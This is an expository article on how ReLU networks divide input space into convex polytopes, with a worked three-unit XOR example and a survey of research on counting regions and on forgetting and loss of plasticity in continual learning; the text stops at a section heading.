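# How neural networks divide their input space into polytopes, and what this says about learning new concepts and forgetting old ones

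## The question: where a new concept goes in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. In one common type, each unit outputs either zero or a value that grows in proportion to its total input. These units divide the space of possible inputs into flat-sided regions, or polytopes, and within each one the network only multiplies and adds. Researchers have described this division since at least 2010, and in 2022 a group that studies what networks have learned proposed polytopes as the basic element for describing a network's concepts. The proposal concerns networks that have finished training. It leaves open what happens when such a network has to handle a kind of thing it was not trained on, and why training on the new thing so often damages what the network could already do.

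### Units, layers and training

A photograph enters a network as a list of numbers, several for each pixel. One can treat the list as a single point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries, the input space. A unit multiplies each entry by a number of its own (its weight for that entry), adds up the products, and then adds one more number, its bias. A ReLU unit, short for rectified linear unit, outputs the result when it is positive and zero otherwise:

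output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Take a unit with weights 2 and −1 and bias −1. The input (3, 1) gives 6 − 1 − 1 = 4, so the unit is on and outputs 4. The input (1, 3) gives 2 − 3 − 1 = −2, so the unit is off and outputs zero.

A layer is a set of units that all receive the same list of numbers. Their outputs form a new list, which is the input to the next layer. This new list is also a point in a space, called the layer's activation space. In a classifier, the last layer, called the decision layer, has no ReLU step. It gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

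Without the ReLU step, a layer would be an affine map, which is a linear map plus a constant shift. It would send x to Ax + c, where A is a table of multipliers and c is a fixed list of numbers. Two affine maps in a row make another affine map, so a stack of such layers could do no more than a single one. The ReLU step prevents this. But the network is still a single affine map across all inputs that share the same pattern of on and off units, because each unit that is on passes its sum along unchanged and each unit that is off contributes nothing. Those inputs make up a polytope.

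Training sets a network's weights and biases, and the standard procedure is gradient descent, which Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk describe in *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024). A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers on a batch of examples. For each weight and bias, the procedure calculates the rate at which the loss would change with it, subtracts a small multiple of that rate from the weight or bias, and then repeats with another batch. The weights and biases determine both where the polytopes lie and which affine map applies in each, and the maps must join without gaps where polytopes meet. A training step therefore cannot, in general, change one polytope without affecting its neighbours.

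A concept is a kind of input that people want the network to treat the same way, such as a class of pictures or the meaning of a word. This definition doesn't specify how the network represents the concept. A concept might be one polytope, a cluster of thousands, a direction in activation space, or something less simple.

### Three ways to take in an okapi

Suppose a classifier trained on photographs of horses, zebras, giraffes and some other mammals, but not okapis, is given a photograph of an okapi, a relative of the giraffe with a brown coat and white stripes on its legs. Polytopes fill the entire input space, so the photograph lies in one of them, and the affine map there produces a score for each of the classes the network was trained on. An ordinary classifier can only choose one of these old labels. *Zero-shot* methods aim to recognise classes without any training examples of them.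 *Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (2013) shows photographs for which a standard classifier outputs only labels from its training list, while two zero-shot methods output labels that the image classifier never trained on.

"Taking in" the okapi can therefore mean several things, and they put quite different demands on the network.

The existing weights may already suffice. The layers may respond to leg stripes and head shape in a combination that sends okapi photographs to one neighbourhood of activation space, apart from the zebras and giraffes. The network then lacks only a name for them, which a description can supply. *ZEST* (2020) gives the example of a person who has seen horses but no zebra, and who can pick out a zebra from a text that mentions hooves, a mane and black and white stripes. Machines usually do this by mapping pictures and descriptions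 into a common space where related items lie close together, as *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) explains. Because a language model may lack accurate knowledge of the potentially rare species involved, that work draws its descriptions from summaries of reliable outside sources. In such a space, an okapi photograph would get the label whose description lies nearest, without any change to the weights. The plain animal classifier could not do this because it cannot place text in its activation space.

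A second possibility is to add an output to a frozen network, a trained network whose existing weights no longer change. The decision layer gains an okapi score, which needs one new weight for each unit in the layer below and one new bias. Training on okapi photographs adjusts only those numbers. The polytopes of the earlier layers stay where they were, so the new output has to rely on whatever separation between okapis and giraffes the frozen layers already provide. In *Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) use a similar procedure to measure how good the layers' features are. They freeze the layers, train a new linear classifier on the layers' outputs, and use its accuracy as the measure. Their classifier trains on all the data, old and new, which is more favorable than training a single okapi output on its own.

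The remaining option is to continue gradient descent on okapi photographs with all the weights free. The network can then learn a distinction it lacked, but the polytopes and their affine maps change for giraffe photographs as well as for okapi photographs. Developers tend to avoid this. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) states that simply continuing to train on new data is usually not effective, and that the most common way to add a substantial amount of new data has been to discard the old network and train another from scratch on the old and new data together. For a large language model, that can cost millions of dollars each time.

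Real experiments often mix these procedures. In one test, Dohare and colleagues add new outputs as new classes arrive and keep training the layers underneath. Success in such a test is hard to attribute to either change alone. The difference matters for the polytope picture because the earlier polytopes stay fixed when the network is frozen but can move when it is retrained.

### Forgetting, and what is easily confused with it

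Forgetting is the loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. The usual measure comes from Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. Write a(l, j) for the accuracy on test images of task j once the network has trained on tasks 1 to l. The forgetting of task j after task k is then

forgetting = (highest a(l, j) for any l before k) − a(k, j)

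or, in words, the best earlier accuracy minus the present one. In their worked example the accuracy on task 1 is 0.7 after the first task, 0.8 after the second, 0.6 after the third and 0.5 after the fourth. Forgetting is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An older measure compared the present accuracy with the value just after the task's own training, and would give 0.2, which hides the fact that the second task had helped. A negative value means that later training improved the earlier task. Averaging over all earlier tasks gives one figure for the whole network, and the survey *Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) reports that average alongside ordinary accuracy. Khilar (2026), in *Continual Learning as a Multiphase Moving-Boundary Problem*, still uses the same drop from best to final accuracy.

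Measured forgetting depends heavily on which classes the network must choose between at test time. Chaudhry and colleagues distinguish tests that tell the network which task a picture belongs to from tests that do not. If the okapi is a task by itself, telling the network the task gives away the answer, so the useful test is one where the network must choose among horse, zebra, giraffe and okapi. But if an okapi output is added to a frozen network, some giraffe photographs may now get a higher okapi score than giraffe score. Accuracy on giraffes then falls, which counts as forgetting under the formula, although no old weight has changed and every photograph's giraffe score is the same as before.

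So the measure detects damage but doesn't show where it is. According to *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* (2026), gradient updates for the new task can overwrite the representations that earlier tasks relied on, and updates to the output layer can pull the surfaces that separate the old classes toward the new classes. Khilar attributes the overwriting to shared weights, because tasks with separate weights would not interfere with each other.

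Loss of plasticity is a different failure from forgetting. A network that starts mislabelling giraffes after it learns okapis has forgotten. If a network has already trained on hundreds of other species and now learns okapis worse than a newly initialised network would, it has lost plasticity, even if it still labels giraffes correctly. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes forgetting as the elimination of useful information and loss of plasticity as an inability to take in more of it.

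Dohare and colleagues measured the second failure separately from forgetting. They took pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained each network to tell apart one pair after another, testing it each time only on the pair it had just learned. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early pairs. By the 2,000th pair they did little better than a linear network, and at some settings worse. In a second experiment, the researchers added the classes of CIFAR-100, another image collection, five at a time and kept the old classes in the training data. The earlier training helped up to about 40 classes, but with all 100 the network was 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch on the same classes.

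It is uncertain how general this is. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) point out that most such experiments switch abruptly between tasks, and they found much milder losses when each task changed gradually into the next. They also distinguish two problems that the term covers, failing to fit the new training data and failing to generalise from it.

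Even a network with neither problem may do worse than one trained on everything at once. Hess and colleagues trained networks first to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and then to tell small digits from large ones in noisy images. The final test was to tell odd digits from even ones in noisy images. They saved a copy of the network after each stage and gave a linear classifier the features of both copies, so that nothing could be forgotten. The classifier still did worse than one using the features of a single network trained on both kinds of image together. Similarly, a network that trains on giraffes one month and okapis the next may never form the features that tell them apart, because its training never rewarded them. Poor accuracy on okapis and giraffes after sequential training is therefore not enough to show that the network forgot something.

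### From a kind of unit to a theory of regions

The idea that ReLU units divide up space dates from about the time they became popular. In *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Nair and Hinton (2010) mainly wanted to improve accuracy. On a difficult set of photographs of toys, a network with one hidden layer and no pre-training had an error rate of 17.8% with rectified units, compared with 23.0% with units that are only on or off. Near the end of the paper, they observe that N rectified units can divide the surface of a sphere of high enough dimension into 2ᴺ regions, each with a different linear model.

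Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, compared networks by their number of regions. A network with more regions has more pieces with which to approximate a curved surface, and they showed that deep networks can have far more regions than shallow ones with the same number of units. They also cautioned that the regions of a deep network are not independent, because the maps that apply in them share parameters, which directly affects how a network can add a new concept. They considered this dependence good, because a deep network with independent regions would grossly overfit its training data. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, explained the advantage of depth as folding. A layer can map several separate parts of its input space onto the same outputs, and whatever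 the later layers compute from those outputs then applies to all of those parts.

Earlier work mostly counted the regions. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, began to interpret them using the theory of splines, which are functions made of simple pieces joined together. A ReLU unit outputs the larger of two affine functions, one of which is always zero, and a network composes layers of these maxima. They showed that the network in effect compares each input with one template per class, and that the templates depend on the input's region. They also treated two inputs in the same region as similar in the network's terms, and used this to define a distance between images. The theory remains in use, for instance in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026).

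*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) proposed polytopes, and groups of neighbouring polytopes, as the basic units for describing a trained network. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how such a network produces its outputs, had earlier tried single units. But many units respond to unrelated things; one in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. The favoured alternative was the features-as-directions view, on which a network represents a concept as a direction in activation space and the distance along it expresses only strength. Black and colleagues objected that lengthening an activation vector without turning it can change the network's output. When they scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah, because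 the scaling had switched later units on or off and so moved the vector into another polytope. They also made three predictions about where meanings change in activation space and where directions stop being reliable, but none about learning a new concept after training or losing an old one.

Two questions remain. Does the division into polytopes explain how a network learns a new concept? And what does it predict about forgetting? To answer the first, we must be able to predict whether adding an output to the frozen network will be enough for it to recognize okapis, or whether the weights must change. Knowing that the okapi lands in some polytope is not enough, because every possible input to every ReLU network does. To answer the second, we must be able to predict which of the old animals the network will recognize less well after the weights change.

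## How a ReLU network divides its input space

To predict how a classifier will treat an okapi, we need to know where the classifier's polytopes lie and what it computes in each one. Image classifiers have too many polytopes to list, but a network with two inputs and three ReLU units has only seven, and it shows most of the behavior that matters in larger networks.

### Three units, seven polytopes

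A unit's weighted sum plus bias, w·x + b, is zero along a flat surface, which is a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three, and a hyperplane if there are more. This surface, the unit's boundary, separates inputs that turn the unit on from inputs that leave it off. As Balestriero and colleagues describe in their survey, the boundary is perpendicular to the weight vector w and lies |b|/‖w‖ from the origin, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Doubling all the weights and the bias doubles the unit's output but doesn't move the boundary.

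Now take three units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂)

h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

f = h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃

The boundary of h₁ is the vertical axis, that of h₂ is the horizontal axis, and that of h₃ is the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). These three lines cut the plane into seven polytopes. Six are unbounded, and the seventh is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1).

A spline code identifies each polytope with one digit per unit, 1 if the unit is on there and 0 if it is off. The point (0.2, 0.3) lies inside the triangle, where h₁ and h₂ are on and h₃ is off, so its code is 110. Three digits allow eight codes, but 001 cannot occur because x₁ and x₂ would both have to be zero or less and still add up to more than 1.

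| Code | Where it holds | f |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| 100 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ |
| 010 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₂ |
| 110 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 | x₁ + x₂ |
| 101 | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − 2x₂ |
| 011 | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − 2x₁ − x₂ |
| 111 | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ > 1 | 2 − x₁ − x₂ |
| 001 | nowhere | none |

The network outputs 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1), and 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1). This is the exclusive-or function (XOR), which no single affine map can compute. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) describes a different network, for a slightly modified XOR problem, that has only three polytopes. So the task alone doesn't determine how a network divides its input space.

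The inputs that share a code satisfy a list of inequalities, one per unit, and each inequality restricts them to one side of a flat boundary. These inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) proves this for a single layer, and *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2017) proves that a whole ReLU network divides its input space into convex polytopes. The inputs that share a code therefore form one connected region, and if two photographs share a code, every blend of them does too.

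Impossible codes soon outnumber possible ones. In an example from Jane Street, a trading firm that published pictures of such partitions, eight units with two inputs have 256 conceivable codes, of which only 37 occur.

### The affine map of a polytope

The third column of the table need not be worked out case by case. Put the first layer's weights in a matrix W₁ with one row per unit, its biases in a list b₁, and the output weights in a row W₂:

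W₁ = rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1);  b₁ = (0, 0, −1);  W₂ = (1, 1, −2)

An off unit contributes nothing, just as if its row of W₁ and its entry in b₁ were zero. To write this as a formula, let D be the matrix with the spline code along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Multiplying by D erases the rows of the off units and leaves the other rows alone. Inside the polytope with that code,

f(x) = W₂D(W₁x + b₁) = (W₂DW₁)x + W₂Db₁

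For code 110, D sets the third row to zero. The remaining rows, weighted by 1 and 1, sum to (1, 1), and the constant is 0, so f = x₁ + x₂. For code 111, D keeps all three rows. Their weighted sum is (1, 0) + (0, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (−1, −1), and the constant is (−2)(−1) = 2, so f = 2 − x₁ − x₂.

A deeper network repeats the step once per layer. With L layers, the last of which has no ReLU step, the matrix for a polytope is

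A = W_L D_{L−1} W_{L−1} ⋯ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁

and each layer's bias passes through the same masked matrices from its own layer onward. Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, and Wei, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *AffineLens*, both give the formula in full. Nothing in it is an approximation. It also covers more than plain ReLU layers. Some units pass on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero, and for these one writes the fraction into D. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values, is an affine map once training has ended. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, add that a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image classifiers, is an ordinary layer in which most weights are zero.

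The toy network also shows the parameter sharing that Pascanu and colleagues pointed out. Seven unrelated affine maps of two inputs would take 21 numbers to specify, but the network produces its seven from 12 weights and biases.

### Why later boundaries bend

If we add a second-layer unit, g = ReLU(f − 0.5), its boundary is the set of points where f = 0.5. Because f has a different formula in each polytope, we have to find the boundary separately in each.

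In polytope 100, where f = x₁, the set where f = 0.5 is the vertical half-line x₁ = 0.5 below the point (0.5, 0). In the triangle, it is the segment x₁ + x₂ = 0.5 from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5). In polytope 010, it is the horizontal half-line x₂ = 0.5 going left from (0, 0.5). The three pieces form one continuous line that bends at (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

The boundary has a second half, because f decreases again beyond the slanting line and passes 0.5 a second time. This second crossing lies along x₁ + 2x₂ = 1.5 in polytope 101, x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in 111, and 2x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in 011. These pieces also join, with bends at (1.5, 0) and (0, 1.5). In polytope 000, f is 0 everywhere, so g is off there. The single unit g therefore has a boundary made of two separate bent lines, and it is on in the band between them. The band contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the two inputs for which exclusive-or is 1.

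In the first layer's activation space, whose coordinates are h₁, h₂ and h₃, the boundary of g is the plane h₁ + h₂ − 2h₃ = 0.5, which has no bends. The first layer maps the plane of inputs into this space as a creased sheet, with one crease along each first-layer boundary. Where g's plane cuts the sheet, the cut changes direction at every crease it crosses. Humayun and colleagues use the algebraic version of this picture to compute partitions. Within each polytope, they replace the activations with the affine function of x that holds there, which gives one straight piece of boundary per polytope. A third layer adds boundaries that can bend at those of both earlier layers. Raghu and colleagues show this in a drawing of a network with three layers of four units.

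How sharp is a bend? Balestriero, Cosentino and colleagues (2019), in *The Geometry of Deep Networks*, give the angle for the surface that separates two classes, and the same rule works for any unit's boundary. If α and α′ are the lists of slopes on the two sides, then

cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖)

At (0.5, 0) the slopes change from (1, 0) to (1, 1), a bend of 45°. At (1.5, 0) they change from (−1, −2) to (−1, −1), a bend of about 18°. Both bends lie on the horizontal axis, where h₂ switches. At the first point h₁ is the only other unit on, while at the second both h₁ and h₃ are on, so the same switch changes the direction of the total slope less. The 2019 paper derives this tendency for bends to be sharper where fewer units are on, in the case of two-layer networks whose first-layer weight lists are perpendicular to each other.

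Apart from special cases, a second-layer line can't stop at the edge of a region. The output of a ReLU network is continuous, and Balestriero and colleagues prove in the 2019 paper that a boundary reaching the edge of a region must continue into the next one. Outside those special cases, Jane Street is therefore wrong to write that a line may stop where the code needed to continue it is impossible. In the toy network, the boundary of g never enters polytope 000, but it goes around it rather than stopping.

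The new unit cuts six of the seven polytopes in two, so there are now 13, each with a four-digit code. Later layers can subdivide polytopes but never merge them, though they can make the difference between two polytopes irrelevant. If g is the network's only output, the output is zero in all seven polytopes where g is off, whatever their first three digits. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) points out this exception to the usual assumption that each code has its own map. Wei and colleagues define regions as the largest connected areas with a single affine map, regardless of code. Under their definition, the 13 polytopes form eight regions: six where g is on, and two where it is off, one on each side of the band.

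The partition can also start at a later layer. Black and colleagues define a spline code for any run of consecutive layers, and the code identifies a polytope in the space of activations that enter the first of those layers. For the last part of the image classifier InceptionV1, that space has 40,768 dimensions. In the toy network, the partition of the first layer's activation space has only the flat boundary of g, which divides the space into two polytopes.

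A single run of the network, whatever its size, gives the code of an input. Describing the polytope around that input takes more work. Zhang and Wu studied networks with three layers of 1,024 units, trained on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. Each polytope in such a network is the solution set of 4,640 inequalities: 3,072 from the units and two for each pixel's permitted range. To list the polytopes in a bounded part of the input space, Wei and colleagues go layer by layer and use linear programming, a standard method that can determine whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution. In the toy network, this method would show that the inequalities for code 001 have no solution.

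### Do neighbouring polytopes act alike?

Two polytopes that share a stretch of boundary normally have codes that differ in a single digit. Black and colleagues infer that neighbours apply similar maps, provided that no unit has unusually large weights, and that the number of differing digits (the Hamming distance) roughly indicates how much two maps differ. If they are right, a group of neighbouring polytopes can represent one concept; otherwise, an okapi photograph just across a boundary from the giraffes might get entirely different scores.

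The formula for A shows what crossing one boundary changes. Suppose unit k switches on and every other digit stays the same. Only one entry in one of the D matrices changes, from 0 to 1, and the new matrix A′ satisfies

A′ − A = u vᵀ

Here v lists how strongly each input affects unit k's sum, and u lists how strongly unit k's output affects each of the network's outputs. The entry in row i and column j of u vᵀ is uᵢvⱼ, so every row is a multiple of vᵀ and the matrix has rank one.

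In the example, we can leave g aside and give the network a second output equal to h₃. On crossing the slanting line from 110 to 111, u = (−2, 1) and v = (1, 1), so the difference between the two maps' matrices has the rows (−2, −2) and (1, 1). If the input moves parallel to the line, each output changes by the same amount in either polytope. The two maps differ only for movement across the line. The difference still has rank one in the unusual case where several units switch at the same boundary. The two maps must agree everywhere on the stretch of boundary they share, or the network's output would jump there, and the matrices of two affine maps that agree on a stretch of hyperplane can differ only by a matrix of rank one.

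But rank one doesn't mean small. At a point just past the boundary, the output differs from what the old map would have given by

u × ‖v‖ × (distance past the boundary)

The difference between two neighbouring regions' maps is zero on their shared boundary and grows in proportion to distance from it, at a rate that can take any value. In the toy network, crossing from 110 to 111 changes the slopes of f from (1, 1) to (−1, −1). A weight of only −2 causes this change. At (0.6, 0.6), a short way past the line, f is 0.8, where the triangle's map would give 1.2. If the weight were −200, f at the same point would be −38.8, but every first-layer boundary and all seven codes would stay the same.

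Hamming distance is a poor measure of how much slopes differ here too. Codes 000 and 110 differ in two digits, and their slopes differ by (1, 1). Codes 110 and 111 differ in only one digit, but their slopes differ by (−2, −2), which is twice as large in magnitude.

The condition about large weights should also be read as a condition on the product ‖u‖ ‖v‖ relative to the size of A, because individual weights can be rescaled without changing the network's function. Humayun and colleagues note that one can multiply a layer's weights and biases by a positive constant and divide the next layer's weights by it. The same works for a single unit, so a unit with a huge outgoing weight can be rewritten as one with a modest outgoing weight and huge incoming ones, leaving ‖u‖ ‖v‖ unchanged. In a network of three units, any one of them can dominate the sum. When thousands are on at once, a single unit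 usually supplies a small share of A, so it is reasonable to claim that neighbouring regions have similar maps on average. Black and colleagues expect similar maps "in expectation", which does not guarantee similarity for any particular pair of neighbours.

Measurements on trained image classifiers mostly agree with the averaged version. In the digit networks of Zhang and Wu, the slopes in a polytope were closely related to those in the surrounding ones, slightly less so when the network used batch normalisation. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues, 2022) measured how densely the boundaries lay along straight lines through input space, and how far the network's output deviated from a straight interpolation between its values at the two ends. It compared networks of increasing width, trained on small photographs of which 20% had wrong labels. The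 density of boundaries kept rising with width, but the output deviated less in the widest networks than in the medium ones, and the test error fell along with the deviation. Many of the additional boundaries must have separated polytopes with nearly the same map, or at least with differences that cancelled out along the line.

If the code of an okapi photograph differs in only a few digits from that of a giraffe photograph, the two will probably get similar scores. Confirming this requires comparing the maps that the network applies to them.

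### Layers as max-affine splines

To specify a spline normally means giving both its pieces and the places where they join. In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk use a kind for which the second half is unnecessary. A max-affine spline is the largest of several affine functions:

s(x) = max(a₁·x + b₁, …, a_R·x + b_R)

The function max(0, x, 3x − 4) has one input and equals 0 up to x = 0, then x until x = 2, then 3x − 4. The joins at 0 and 2 fall where one piece overtakes another, so the definition doesn't need to specify them, and they adjust automatically when a slope or an offset changes. This is useful because, as Balestriero and colleagues explain in their survey, choosing the joins of a spline directly is a hard combinatorial problem even with one input, and there is no clear way to do it with many.

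A ReLU unit is a max-affine spline with two pieces, 0 and w·x + b, and outputs the larger one. Max-pooling, which keeps the largest of several values, is also a max-affine spline. Balestriero and Baraniuk call a layer of these splines a max-affine spline operator, so a network is a chain of these operators. The polytopes of each operator form a power diagram, which divides space by adjusted distance to a set of centres.

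A max-affine spline is always convex, which means that on the line segment between two points, it never rises above the straight interpolation between its values at those points. The toy function f is 0 at (0, 0) and at (1, 1) but 1 halfway between them, so no single max-affine spline can equal f, however many pieces it has. The network can represent f because the output layer gives h₃ a negative weight. More generally, Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that a chain of two or more operators can approximate an arbitrary function.

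For plain ReLU networks all this is a restatement of the same geometry. It becomes more than that when the units are smooth.

### Smooth units and soft codes

Many networks, including large language models, use units such as GELU (Gaussian error linear unit) that bend gradually instead of having a corner at zero. These units have no exact switching point, so the networks don't divide their input space into exact polytopes.

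Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, extend the theory by treating the choice of piece as uncertain. Write u for a unit's weighted sum plus bias. A ReLU unit always picks the larger of 0 and u. In the soft version, each piece gets a probability in proportion to the exponential of its value, so the piece u has probability

p = eᵘ / (1 + eᵘ)

and the output is the average of the two pieces, p·u + (1 − p)·0 = p·u. This is the sigmoid-gated linear unit, which others had already proposed on different grounds. A further parameter controls how decisive the choice is. At one extreme it gives ReLU, at the other the plain linear function u/2, and in between it gives a family called swish, in which p depends on a multiple of u. GELU has the same form, u times a probability, except that the probability comes from the normal distribution: it is the chance that a standard normal variable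 falls below u. A member of the swish family comes very close to it. Black and colleagues accordingly treat GELU as covered by the extension.

The spline code then becomes a list of probabilities. In the toy network with GELU units, the point (0.6, 0.6) has the sums 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2. Its hard code was 111, and its soft code is about (0.73, 0.73, 0.58). The output is roughly 0.64, compared with 0.8 with ReLU units. At (6, 6) the sums are 6, 6 and 11, all three probabilities are practically 1, and the smooth network computes almost exactly what the ReLU network does. Soft codes therefore show how close an input is to a boundary, which hard codes do not. At (0.6, 0.6) the third probability is close to one half, but the third digit of the hard code is simply 1.

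The output of a smooth network is no longer affine near a boundary. At each point it is a weighted average of affine maps, but the weights change as the point moves. The average also includes maps that the ReLU network never uses. For example, multiplying the three probabilities as though the units were independent gives the impossible code 001 a weight of about 4% at (0.6, 0.6). How well statements about polytopes apply to a smooth network depends on how many of its units have sums near zero for typical inputs, which can't be determined from the theory alone.

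### The other polytopes

The word polytope also has a second meaning in this field. In superposition, a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions, so the feature directions cannot all be perpendicular and they interfere with each other. In small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained to study this, the feature directions spread out into regular geometric arrangements. For example, the tips of five directions spaced evenly in a plane form the corners of a pentagon. The pentagon is a polytope, but its corners are directions that can be read off the weights. Unlike the regions of a ReLU network, it doesn't contain a set of inputs with a common code, it doesn't fill the space together with others, and no unit switches when an activation crosses one of its sides. Black and colleagues warn against confusing the two.

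ReLU boundaries reduce interference between directions that are not orthogonal. When five directions form a pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so an activation of strength 1 along one contributes 0.31 along the next. A unit aligned with that second direction, with a bias of −0.4, stays off and removes the interference. At strength 2 the contribution is 0.62, which switches the unit on and puts the activation in a different polytope, even though its direction has not changed.

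## How many polytopes there are and where training puts them

The toy network has seven polytopes because three lines in a plane nearly always make seven pieces. The general rule assumes that the boundaries are in general position, which for lines in a plane means that no two are parallel and no three meet at one point. If n such boundaries cut a space of d dimensions, the number of pieces is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

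where C(n, i), or "n choose i", is the number of ways to pick i things out of n. Three lines in the plane give 1 + 3 + 3 = 7.

Drawing the lines one at a time shows why. The first line cuts the plane into two pieces. The second line crosses the first, which divides the second into two stretches. Each stretch cuts an existing piece in two, making four pieces. The third line crosses both of the others, so it has three stretches and adds three pieces, for a total of seven. In higher dimensions, too, a new boundary adds one piece for each part that the old boundaries cut it into.

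Random weights almost always put a layer's boundaries in general position, and any other position gives fewer pieces. The formula also gives the 37 codes in Jane Street's example of eight units and two inputs, since 1 + 8 + 28 = 37. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, trained networks with four inputs and one layer of eight units and counted 163 polytopes in each, the number the formula gives. So in a network with one hidden layer, training moves the polytopes but rarely changes their number.

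If there are no more units than inputs, the sum equals 2ⁿ, so every possible code occurs somewhere. If there are many more units than inputs, the sum is close to nᵈ/d!.

### What depth makes possible and what usually happens

In a deeper network the boundaries bend, and the number of polytopes can be far larger. Montúfar and colleagues prove that with d inputs and L layers of n₁, …, n_L units, each layer having at least d units, some choice of weights gives at least

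(n₁/d)ᵈ × … × (n_{L−1}/d)ᵈ × [C(n_L, 0) + … + C(n_L, d)]

polytopes, where one rounds each quotient down to a whole number. For two inputs and three layers of eight units, this is 16 × 16 × 37 = 9,472. A single layer of 24 units can make only 301.

Their proof builds such a network by folding. Take four units that all read the same input x, and let the next layer combine them as

max(0, x) − 2 max(0, x − 1) + 2 max(0, x − 2) − 2 max(0, x − 3)

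Between 0 and 4, this function rises to 1 and falls back to 0 twice. The inputs 0.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.7 all give 0.3, so the later layers treat them identically. Eight units can do this to both inputs, which folds 16 squares of the input plane onto one. Any boundary that the next layer draws across that square appears in all 16. If the second layer folds again, there are 256 copies, and the third layer cuts each one into 37 pieces.

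Networks with ordinary weights have far fewer polytopes than the folding network. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) finds that, in a network with random starting weights, the average number of polytopes along a stretch of a straight line through input space is proportional to the number of units, however many layers they form. The line enters a new polytope each time some unit's sum passes zero. For one unit to add many polytopes, its sum has to rise and fall repeatedly, crossing zero each time. This requires either very steep slopes or slopes and biases that fit together precisely, as in the folding network. Random weights of the usual size rarely produce either, and in the paper's experiments a unit contributed about one crossing on average.

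Hanin and Rolnick's second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), extended this from lines to the whole input space. For a network with N units and d inputs, the average number of polytopes per unit of volume is at most (TN)ᵈ/d!, where T depends on how steep the units' sums are and how tightly the biases cluster. Depth doesn't appear in the formula. Their rule of thumb for the total number of polytopes is Nᵈ/d!. For 24 units and two inputs, this gives 288, close to the 301 for a single layer.

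Montúfar and colleagues studied how many polytopes the best choice of weights can produce, while Hanin and Rolnick studied how many an average choice produces, so both results can hold. The weights that produce enormous numbers of polytopes are also fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a known construction, in which 3n + 4 units produce a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, most of the teeth disappeared. A small enough change destroys no polytope, as Montúfar and colleagues had pointed out, because each one has some volume, but finer teeth survive only smaller changes.

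The theorem doesn't rule out that training finds the rare weights, since T could grow as the weights change. Hanin and Rolnick therefore set tasks for which extra polytopes would help. They trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The networks started near the 96²/2 = 4,608 polytopes that the rule of thumb predicts. The count rose during training, but never beyond a small multiple of its starting value. The theorem doesn't cover networks whose units share weights, as those in convolutional layers do, although Hanin and Rolnick expect a similar result there.

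"Few" here means few compared with the maximum. Zhang and Wu's digit networks have 3,072 units and take 784 pixels as input. A single layer with that many units and inputs would have about 10⁷⁵⁶ polytopes. The standard training set of handwritten digits has only 60,000 images, so nearly all of those polytopes would contain no training data.

### Faces and neighbours

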